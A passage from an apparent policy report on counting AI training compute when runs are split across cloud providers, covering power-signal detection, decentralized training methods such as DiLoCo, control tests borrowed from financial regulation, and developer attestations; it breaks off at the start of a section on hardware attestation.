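*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a faster signal. In synchronous training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises during the calculation and drops during the exchange. In simulations, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only two readings a second. A parallel split should leave the rhythm in power use intact at each site, provided the site's own chips still work in step.

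Disguising training takes a lot of extra compute here too. Of the eight strategies Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only one hid training from their method in more than about a quarter of observations. In a small experiment on a real chip, versions of that strategy needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to train a model to the same standard, which would add to the total the developer wanted to hide. With a day of readings, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. The experiment used a model of only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

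The power data came from a simulated data centre, in which the main job accounted for nine-tenths of the AI workload's peak power. A customer who rents a small part of a large building would probably be harder to pick out. The method also detects a regular rhythm that some work other than training can produce, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model.

The evidence gives some confidence that a provider could recognise a large training run that nobody had tried to disguise. It is weaker on false alarms and on how well the methods work with thousands of chips. Better data exist for testing false alarms, at least. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* lists a public set of 880,000 job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covering six months of 2023 and including pre-training, fine-tuning and the use of finished models. The jobs were real, although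 training has changed since then.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the technical differences between training and the use of finished models may shrink, which would make classification harder. Even perfect classification would miss the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European total includes.

### Beyond the provider's own records

The most obvious thing a provider can't see is how much of the run's compute other providers supplied. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* listed Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as having partnerships with both Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Each cloud company could count the hours on its own chips, but could not tell from them whether both sets of chips had trained the same Claude model. Because the partnerships were public, an overseer would at least know whom to ask. If a developer doesn't disclose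 its suppliers, the best clue a provider has is the metered traffic to outside addresses, which doesn't show how much computing happens there.

A developer's own data centres are harder to cover because no outside supplier keeps a record of them. If the developer in the example also used a site of its own that did as much work as each provider's, the true total would be about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, but the five providers' records would still add up to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to companies that supply their own computing, but they recognise that such a company has a motive to report falsely and nobody independent to contradict it. For such companies, they suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

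The last gap is compute used before the customer arrived. A training job can start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and the compute used to produce that checkpoint may belong in the total. The provider might notice a large file entering its cluster, but the file's size depends on the number of parameters, not on how long they were trained. A checkpoint with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes whether its developer trained it on one trillion tokens or 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training on one trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, while training on 15 trillion takes 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold.

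## How well training works across separate sites

A sequential split doesn't need special training methods or a very fast connection between providers. An 800-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 20 minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second. The full training state, which includes running averages for each parameter, can be several times larger, but the developer sends it only once per move, and a few hours hardly matter in a run that lasts months.

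A sequential split is slow. If the five providers in the earlier example each hosted their 90 days of training in turn, the run would last 450 days. To finish in 90 days, the developer has to use all five sites at once, which makes the links between them very important.

### Why ordinary parallel training needs fast links

In ordinary data parallelism, sites exchange gradients, which are lists with one number per parameter showing how that parameter should change. The sites have to average their gradients after every batch of text before any of them can start the next.

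Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take

2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 bits ÷ (6 × 10^7 bits per second) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds,

or about eight days. (The 2 covers sending and receiving, and each number takes up 32 bits.) The run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training would last some 5,000 years.

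Cloud data centres have much better connections than homes, but the problem remains. By the same formula, each exchange for a model with 72 billion parameters would take about 15 minutes at 5 gigabits per second. The chips might finish the calculation between exchanges in under a minute, so they would be idle nearly all the time.

Inside a data centre, chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate machines exchange tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora* (a training system, unrelated to the AGORA archive of laws). Delays within a data centre last a few microseconds, compared with tens or hundreds of milliseconds over the internet. A run whose chips work in step is also fragile, because one failed chip holds up all the others. Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even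 though it used a single, purpose-built cluster.

### Exchanging updates less often

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of adjusting parameters a little after each batch. In local SGD, each site does this on its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their parameters. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and reaches 1.20 at one site and 1.10 at another, both sites continue from 1.15. If the sites take 500 steps between exchanges, they send 500 times less data than if they exchanged after every step, and the 15-minute exchange adds an average of less than two seconds per step.

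DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, replaces the plain average with something more effective. It treats the whole change at each site as if it were one large gradient. For M sites,

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + ... + (θ − θ_M)]

Here θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on stand for each site's parameters at the end. In the example, Δ is −0.15, and subtracting it from 1.00 gives the same 1.15 as before. But DiLoCo also applies momentum, which moves the parameters further in the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging.

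Later versions reduce communication further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in fragments while the chips keep computing, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. Developers can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and keep the rest for a later round.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and this does more harm as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI takes earlier scaling experiments to mean that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A developer would need about 1.5 times as many operations to get an equally good model, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as many. This helps overseers slightly, because splitting a run can push it over a compute threshold. A model that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP at one site would take about 1.2 × 10^25 across eight, which is above the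 European threshold of 10^25.

The penalty may be smaller with newer methods. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters across eight separate groups of chips and got roughly the same benchmark scores as with ordinary training. However, such scores vary by a point or so by chance, which could hide a modest loss. Their longest comparison, a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, also used only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

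### Runs over the open internet

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the DiLoCo experiment with a model of 150 million parameters and then trained one with 1.1 billion. Four groups of machines on different continents worked for about 67 minutes between exchanges of updates. Later that year, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. At most 14 sites took part at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. They trained for about 38 minutes per round and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates.

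Covenant-72B is the largest run of this kind with a published account of both its size and its training data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, with a blockchain coordinating and rewarding their work. Each round added updates from up to 20 contributors to the model, and every contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

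The contributors trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time training. Heavy compression made this possible. From every 4,096 numbers in an update, a contributor sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each update was therefore about 146 times smaller than the full list. Contributors sent one every 30 steps instead of after each step, which brought the total reduction in uploaded data to about 4,400 times, so low traffic between two providers is only weak evidence that their jobs are unrelated. The contributors also sent their updates through a commercial storage service, so an overseer tracing the other sites from traffic records would have to ask the storage company.

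The resulting model was respectable by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much the slow links reduced performance.

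By the 6ND formula, Covenant-72B took

C ≈ 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The European threshold is about 21 times this estimate, and the American state thresholds are about 210 times it. An estimate based on hardware would be larger, because an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round but the system used updates from only 16.9. If all contributors did the same amount of work, the chips performed about 44 per cent more operations than the formula counts. The European rules might well include these extra operations, as they include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded.

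In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, rather than for Covenant-72B. The company says it developed the model with China Mobile. The underlying paper, *DiLoCoX* (2025), reports that a model of that size can be trained over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. But the company's claim is about parameter count, and a model of that size would overtake Covenant-72B in compute only after training on about 740 billion tokens. Epoch AI also gives a range for earlier internet runs that reaches 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above Covenant-72B. The largest model it lists is Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, and training it on the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lidin and colleagues report would take about half that much compute.

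Nobody appears to have published a larger run by October 2026, although such projects are easy to miss. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues reported in July, was much smaller but let people take part with ordinary gaming hardware. Over 40 days, 330 machines joined, most with consumer chips on internet connections.

Each machine held only some of the model's layers and passed its results to a machine with the next layers. A site's share of the compute in such a run is therefore about six times the parameters it holds times the tokens it processes, and the shares still add up to 6ND. The run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. An overseer who assumed normal efficiency would overestimate the run's compute by more than half.

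| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by 6ND | Increase needed to reach 10^25 | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 170 times | 1,700 times |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 35 times | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 times | 210 times |
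| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 390 times | 3,900 times |

### Rented clusters and private networks

The figures in the table don't limit what a frontier developer can do with its own data centres. A large company can connect a few enormous sites with fast cables and train across them much as it would in one building. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

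A developer that rents from several cloud companies is somewhere in between. It has no private cables, but it can use thousands of data-centre chips at each site and links much faster than a volunteer's. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, reports the closest published test. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

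Unlike the original DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't make sites wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the method kept 88 per cent of the computing time useful. With ordinary training, the figure was 58 per cent if training could continue without the failed chips and 27 per cent if it couldn't. The real experiments used thousands of chips.

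The number of sites can also change during a run. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four groups of chips and added up to twelve more when capacity was available, which cut training time by 38 per cent with the same total compute. A customer's short rental at another provider may therefore be part of a much longer run, and an overseer can't rule it out just because the dates don't match.

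After this test, it is unsafe to assume that rival clouds couldn't jointly train one of the largest models. The test doesn't prove that they could, because Google owned all four regions and the model's 12 billion parameters are few by frontier standards. For a well-funded developer, finding enough chips now looks like a bigger obstacle than connecting them.

### The dispute over thresholds

Dean Ball anticipated this problem in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He already disliked compute thresholds because falling prices bring ever smaller firms under them, while better algorithms let small models do what only large ones could do before. Splitting gave him another reason, because the customer checks then under discussion would have applied only to customers who used more than a certain amount of compute. He thought anyone who wanted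 to avoid the checks would know exactly what amount to stay below at each facility, and that splitting a run into three or four pieces might be enough.

Ball was not very worried that leading companies would do this, and he was unsure whether a run could span data centres with different owners or use different types of chip. Both doubts are weaker now, because at least 70 contributors took part in Covenant-72B, and Google has combined two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality.

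Lennart Heim, who led the work on *Governing Through the Cloud*, and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Using more sites does not necessarily mean involving more owners, and only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of hardware. Anyone trying to build enough capacity in secret would need a lot of money and scarce chips. In 2026, Rahman found that a developer could pass a threshold using only small sites, but at a steeply rising cost.

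The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ball is right about limits that each facility checks on its own, but his criticism is much weaker against the developer's own duty to count compute. Heim and Pilz rely on somebody combining the records, since the small number of cloud companies doesn't help if none of them shares information. Transformer suggests that a government programme for sharing information between these companies could stop a customer from hiding a run among them.

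Google's test has weakened Transformer's argument that anyone linking many small sites would need large fibre projects, which governments could easily spot. Douillard says the 2 to 5 gigabits per second in that test are fairly easy to get from existing connections between data centres, with no new network to build.

The links between sites matter even less in reinforcement learning, as Transformer recognises. Much of the work is having a model write many attempts at a problem, which separate sites can do without constant contact. In INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect project with more than 800 machines, the machines that wrote the attempts used about four times as much compute as those that trained the model on them. By that measure, around 80 per cent of the compute would have looked to a provider like ordinary use of a finished model.

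Epoch AI is more worried about whether volunteer projects can gather enough chips than about bandwidth. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Equipment worth as much as the Bitcoin network's, about $30 billion, could supply about 3 × 10^27. From these two comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's volunteer training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because neither Folding@home nor the Bitcoin network was built to train AI, and nobody knows how many owners of such equipment would want to use it for that.

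The compute used in internet training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI still doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade. The legal thresholds, however, are fixed. At twentyfold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Growth has been slower recently, with compute rising about eightfold in the roughly 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year. At that pace, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029.

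These projections rest on very few runs, and the compute of the volunteer projects behind them is unusually easy to count because the projects tend to publish both parameter and token counts. When a single customer spreads a run over several clouds, an overseer may have neither figure, and the customer may use different names with different providers.

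## Tracing accounts and companies to common control

Before adding up compute from several providers, an overseer has to decide which of their customers are really one. The work has four steps:

1. Verify who holds each account.
2. Find the people and companies that own or control the holder.
3. Apply a control test, which is a rule for deciding when several holders count as one.
4. Give the combined group a single identifier that every provider uses.

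Without the last step, Alder Research at one cloud provider and AR Systems Ireland at another would still look like two small customers, even if each provider had carefully checked its customer's documents.

### Finding the owners

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those banks run. A provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would record aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number. It would compare all this with government registries. Most companies already have the information because their banks ask for it.

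The provider would also ask what the compute was for and look into anyone to whom the customer sublet it. A developer can rent through an intermediary, in which case the name on the account tells the provider little. (The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered such resellers too, as Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, describe.)

Under US financial rules, whose definition Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. Both tests are necessary. If a woman owns 60 per cent of a company, which owns 60 per cent of a second, which owns 60 per cent of a third, her stake in the third is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. That is below the threshold, but she can outvote everyone else at each level. A company with thousands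 of small shareholders may have no 25 per cent owner, and the provider then has to find out who runs it.

A customer can hide its owners behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make this harder, but a register helps only if it covers those companies. They also suggest that a government team investigate and spot-check customers itself, since few customers need this much compute. For difficult cases, *Governing Through the Cloud* points to banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. A purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider can ask questions before the work begins.

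The scheme works poorly for split runs. Each provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would complete the identity checks before the customer crossed it. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, but splitting a run produces customers in between. With a threshold of 10^26, the customer's total at each of the five providers in the earlier example would stay below the first warning, so no provider would check who the customer was.

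Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for spotting one entity that poses as several customers, and they want providers to share information with one another. But providers can't usefully compare customers they haven't identified, so identity checks have to start well below the compute threshold for the model.

Reporting rules may need enforcement. US banks mostly neglected their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 to 1985, and regulators did little about it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

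### Choosing a control test

An overseer might want to borrow the definition of "affiliate" in California's SB 53. In the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, an affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. The act does not define control, and it uses "affiliate" only in its $500 million revenue test, not to add up compute. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, written when the figure was $100 million, the revenue test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

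A regulator writing a rule for compute would have to define control. Several tests are possible, and each will sometimes link accounts or companies that are independent and miss others that are under common control.

| Test | Two customers count as one if | Who it wrongly separates | Who it wrongly combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | The same owner holds more than half of each | A developer and a contractor that follows its orders | Subsidiaries that train unrelated models |
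| Lower ownership share, such as 10 or 25 per cent | The same owner holds at least that share of each | The same developer and contractor | Rivals that have a passive investor in common |
| Power to direct | The same person can decide what each one trains | Companies with an informal arrangement that nobody wrote down | Subsidiaries that train unrelated models |
| Shared funding or staff | One pays the other's bills, or the same people work for both | Companies that keep careful separate books | Independent start-ups that share a backer or an office |

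Ownership is the easiest thing to check because companies keep records of their shareholders, but it is only indirect evidence of who decides how a company uses its chips. The power to direct the company is closer to what the overseer wants to know, though the evidence for it may be in private contracts and emails. Shared funding and staff are clues to that power, and a provider can see some of these clues, such as one company paying another's invoices.

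### One ownership tree under two tests

Suppose a parent company, two subsidiaries, a contractor and a joint venture all rent chips under their own names. The parent owns all of subsidiary A and 60 per cent of subsidiary B, and can overrule the managers of both. It owns no part of the contractor but tells it what to train. It owns 40 per cent of the joint venture, but the other partner decides what the venture trains.

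| Customer | Compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Included at 25 per cent ownership? | Included by power to direct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary A | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary B | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | 3 | No | Yes |
| Joint venture | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| **Group total** | | **9.5** | **11** |

The ownership test gives a total of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The power-to-direct test gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is over it. Changing the ownership percentage wouldn't make the two tests agree. A majority test would exclude the joint venture and reduce the total to 8 × 10^25, while a 10 per cent test would still exclude the contractor, because the parent owns none of it.

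An overseer could use ownership to list the companies to ask about, then decide each case by who has the power to direct the company. The contractor would still not be on that list, so the overseer would also need payment records or the parent's own account of who works for it.

### Combining cash at a bank

US banks face the same question when customers who share an owner each deposit less than the $10,000 reporting threshold. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can set the presumption aside if the facts suggest otherwise, for example if the businesses have the same employees and address, or if one repeatedly pays another's expenses.

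In FinCEN's example, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. On the same day, an employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000. The bank should report a single deposit of $11,000 and name both companies.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) describes a real case in which a man FinCEN calls Mr Smith was the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and bank account. But when one account held too little for a withdrawal, the bank took the money from the others, and wages for all three businesses came from a single account. FinCEN told the bank to treat the businesses as one person, and said that common ownership alone would not have been enough.

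A cloud provider could look for similar signs, such as two customers that pay from the same account or share engineers. Banks must also combine transactions made on behalf of the same person, and a similar rule for compute would count the contractor's share, since the contractor trains what the parent tells it to. Subsidiary B's compute would probably not be counted if it had its own staff and money. If subsidiary A shared the parent's staff, the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

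The presumption of independence protects business owners from having unrelated companies lumped together. It also helps a developer that sets up several companies and keeps their books separate. A bank relies on what it learns in the ordinary course of business, and it knows only its own customers. Egan and Heim base their scheme for compute on banks' customer checks, but leave providers to work out when several customers are under common control.

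### Combining positions in futures markets

Futures regulators start from the opposite presumption. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how large a position one trader may hold in certain contracts. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a trader to add together its positions in all accounts whose trading it controls or in which it owns at least 10 per cent. The rule treats people who act under an agreement, even an implied one, as one person.

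A 10 per cent ownership threshold is low. In Markets Media's *Aggrieved Over Aggregation*, a trade group for asset managers objects that such a test could catch passive investors with no influence over a company's trading. The same problem would arise with compute, because an investment fund that owned 10 per cent of each of two competing AI developers would have to add their training runs together.

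The present rule deals with this through exemptions. An owner can leave out a company it partly owns if neither knows the other's trading decisions and they

- use separately developed trading systems,
- enforce written procedures that keep information about trades apart, including separate premises,
- share no employees who control trading decisions, and
- have no risk management system that passes one company's trades or strategy to the other's decision-makers.

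These conditions apply to the extent that the owner knows, or should know, what the company does. According to a CFTC staff letter, an owner "should be aware" of the company's activities if the owner can effectively control the company or routinely has access to information about them. A small investor therefore doesn't have to investigate a company that doesn't share this information with it.

To claim the exemption, the owner files a notice describing the circumstances, and a senior officer certifies that the owner meets the conditions. The CFTC can demand evidence and withdraw the exemption. Even an exempt trader must combine accounts it holds or controls if they follow substantially identical strategies, which makes it harder to run one strategy through several accounts that are separate in name only.

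For compute, the equivalent conditions might be that two companies share no model parameters, no training code and no staff who decide what to train. In the example tree, a 10 per cent test combined with a control test would first include all five customers, for a total of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The parent could then apply to exclude the joint venture, which would reduce the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

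The main advantage of this model is that the developer has to demonstrate independence, whereas a bank has to discover common control itself. That requirement seems reasonable for the few companies that can afford a frontier training run, but it would be excessive for anyone else. Even professional traders have had trouble with the paperwork. CFTC staff have suspended parts of the rule, including some filing duties and the treatment of partly owned companies, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that the latest extension will last until new rules take effect.

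The Illinois wording about groups acting in concert already gives AI law a close counterpart to the CFTC's treatment of people who trade under an agreement.

### One number for every broker

Neither approach gives a group of accounts a name that different companies can all use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had this problem with traders who used several brokers. Each broker could see the trades it handled, but not the trader's total.

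The SEC adopted Rule 13h-1 in 2011 to track large traders across brokers. A large trader is anyone whose transactions in exchange-listed shares and similar securities reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. The trader must register with the SEC, which issues it a unique number. The trader gives this number to all its brokers, who attach it to their records of its trades. Charles Schwab's *The Large Trader Rule*, a broker's guide for clients, gives the same thresholds.

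Under the SEC's large trader rule, Rule 13h-1, control depends on who makes the trading decisions rather than who owns shares. Bloomberg Law's *New Rule 13h-1* quotes the rule as covering anyone who exercises "investment discretion" over accounts, including through other people they control. According to Mondaq's *SEC Release Adopts New Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H Large Trader Reporting*, the SEC designed the definition to reach the ultimate parent company, and the rule forbids splitting up accounts to avoid identification. Traders must also tell their brokers which accounts they control and update their registration every year, or quarterly if the details have changed, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Large Trader Reporting Regime*.

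This arrangement suits split training runs better than the banking model does. The duty to register depends on the trader's total across all brokers, which the trader knows, so no broker has to work it out. A developer could register in the same way once its total compute from all providers passed a certain level, and give its registration number to each of them. The five providers in the earlier example would then each record their share of the run under that number, and an overseer could add up the records without any provider having to investigate who owned the customer. Egan and Heim also propose a unique identifier, but their example is a tax number, which can differ between a parent company and its subsidiary.

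The level could be monthly, as it is for traders. The developer in that example used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day across the five providers, so it would pass a monthly level of 10^25 FLOP in about nine days. A developer that stayed below that level to avoid registering would need more than ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A dishonest developer may not register. In 2010, the SEC proposed that brokers watch for customers whose activity should have led them to register, but a broker can see only the activity in its own accounts. Compute providers can do more because they control access to the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that regulators could require providers to withhold compute for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Regulators could also forbid providers to rent a large cluster to any customer without a registration number.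 The rule would have to cover clusters much smaller than a frontier run requires, or a developer could split the run across several smaller clusters without registering.

### Adding up by model as well

Financial regulators group transactions by person because they want to know what one person is doing with cash, futures or shares. But the AI laws set their compute thresholds per model. A developer can train many models, and several developers can train one together, so the total compute used by a group under common control may differ greatly from the compute used to train any one model.

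A group's total is often higher than the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as its actual training, because developers refine it repeatedly. If a group's accounts added up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the training compute for its model might be between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26. The total can also include separate projects. In the example tree, counting by power to direct gave 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but if subsidiary B was training its own model, the parent's model took only 9 × 10^25 and was under the threshold.

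A compute count based on common control can also be too low. Suppose companies X and Y share no owners, staff or funding, but agree to train one model together while each also trains another.

| Compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Joint model | Other models | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Company Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Both companies** | **11** | **4** | **15** |

An overseer adds across a row to find a company's total and down a column to find the joint model's total. Each company's total is below 10^26, but their joint model took 1.1 × 10^26. Every control test in this section would correctly classify X and Y as separate, so an overseer who added up compute only by controller would miss the model.

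The laws differ in how well they handle such a case. In California, X and Y could each argue that it had neither used nor intended to use enough compute to be a frontier developer. Illinois could treat them as a group acting in concert. A rule like the CFTC's, which combines people who act under an agreement, would also group them, but on its own it would give a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP because it would include the compute for their other models.

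Volunteer projects are a more extreme case. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, counting both individuals and groups, so the average contributor supplied at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. No plausible threshold for customer identity checks would catch amounts this small. Tracing each contributor's owners would also be wasted effort, because the contributors are connected by the model they are training rather than by common ownership.

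An overseer therefore needs compute totals for both groups and individual models. A group's total is easier to get from providers' records and, if those records are complete, it is an upper bound on the compute used for any model the group trained alone. The overseer needs the total for each model if the group is over the threshold, and for any joint project. A regulator could issue an identification number for each developer and each large training run, and providers could record both. But the developer would have to state which jobs belonged to which run, and a provider's ordinary records couldn't confirm the developer's account.

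## What an attestation can establish

An overseer who asks a developer which jobs belonged to which training run needs some reason to believe the answer. The developer can provide a signed declaration, which is a statement by a person or company that is legally responsible for its truth, or a hardware attestation, which is a cryptographic statement by a chip or server about what it is and what software it runs. A declaration can cover facts that no chip could record, such as who controls a company, but the signer may be lying. A hardware attestation covers only the machine that produced it, though it is much harder to fake.

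### What a declaration should contain

The compute estimate that the European Commission already requires would not be enough for a split run, because a single total gives the providers nothing to compare with their own records. A suitable form might have these fields:

| Field | What the developer enters | What an overseer could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model and run | An identification number for the model and for each training run behind it | Jobs that providers recorded under the same number |
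| Expected total compute | An estimate in FLOP, with the method and likely error | The sum of the shares, or 6ND if the model's size and token count are known |
| Providers and owned sites | The name, account, number of chips, dates and expected share for each, and a statement that there are no others | Providers' bills, and power records for owned sites |
| Starting checkpoint | Its origin and the compute behind it, or a statement that training began from random parameters | The declaration for the earlier model |
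| Other work that counts | Compute used for synthetic data or merged models | Bills for jobs that ran finished models |
| Controlling entity | The company that decides what the run trains, and any partners | Providers' customer checks |
| Signature and updates | A senior officer's name, and the changes that require a new version | Later bills |

In the five-provider example, the developer would declare a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and list five shares of 2.1 × 10^25.

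The duty to update an attestation matters because a developer can add sites halfway through a run, as Google did in its experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo. A regulator might require an update whenever a provider joins or the estimated total changes by more than 10 per cent. Crossing a compute threshold should also trigger an update, however small the change. Otherwise, a developer that had declared 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could pass 10^26 without having to update its attestation.

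*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that declarations about how a developer uses its compute can contain its most valuable secrets. Declarations about who owns the compute are much less sensitive. The form above requires no code, training text or parameters, but competitors would still like to know the size of a forthcoming run, so each provider should see only the line about itself.

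### Making a false declaration risky

*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a developer that is willing to break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Whether such a developer lies depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

Suppose a false declaration would save a company $20 million. If an overseer catches one lie in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200 million before lying loses money on average. If cross-checks raise the chance of detection to one in two, the penalty only has to exceed $40 million. A personal penalty for the officer who signs adds a risk that the company can't treat as an ordinary business cost.

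A declaration also has to be specific enough that omitting a provider would make it false. "We used several cloud companies" is true whether the developer used four or five. If the developer used five but names four and states that there were no others, the statement is false, and the developer can hardly claim to have misunderstood the form.

The overseer can send each provider named in the declaration the line about it, and the provider can compare that line with its bills. A developer that declared 4,000 chips at a provider that had rented it 8,000 would fail this check. But providers can contradict only what the developer declares about their own hardware, so the check doesn't find a provider the developer left out.

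To find omissions, the regulator could require each provider to ask its large customers for proof that they have declared their use of that provider. A provider that a customer had omitted would not receive this proof and would have to report the customer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a cloud company fails to report a violation it could reasonably have detected, an investigator could treat that failure as a sign of complicity. This gives providers their own reason to ask for proof.

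### How hardware attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer in which programs can run without the computer's owner being able to read or alter them. Cloud companies sell this protection as "confidential computing". Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia AI chips. In outline, attestation works like this:

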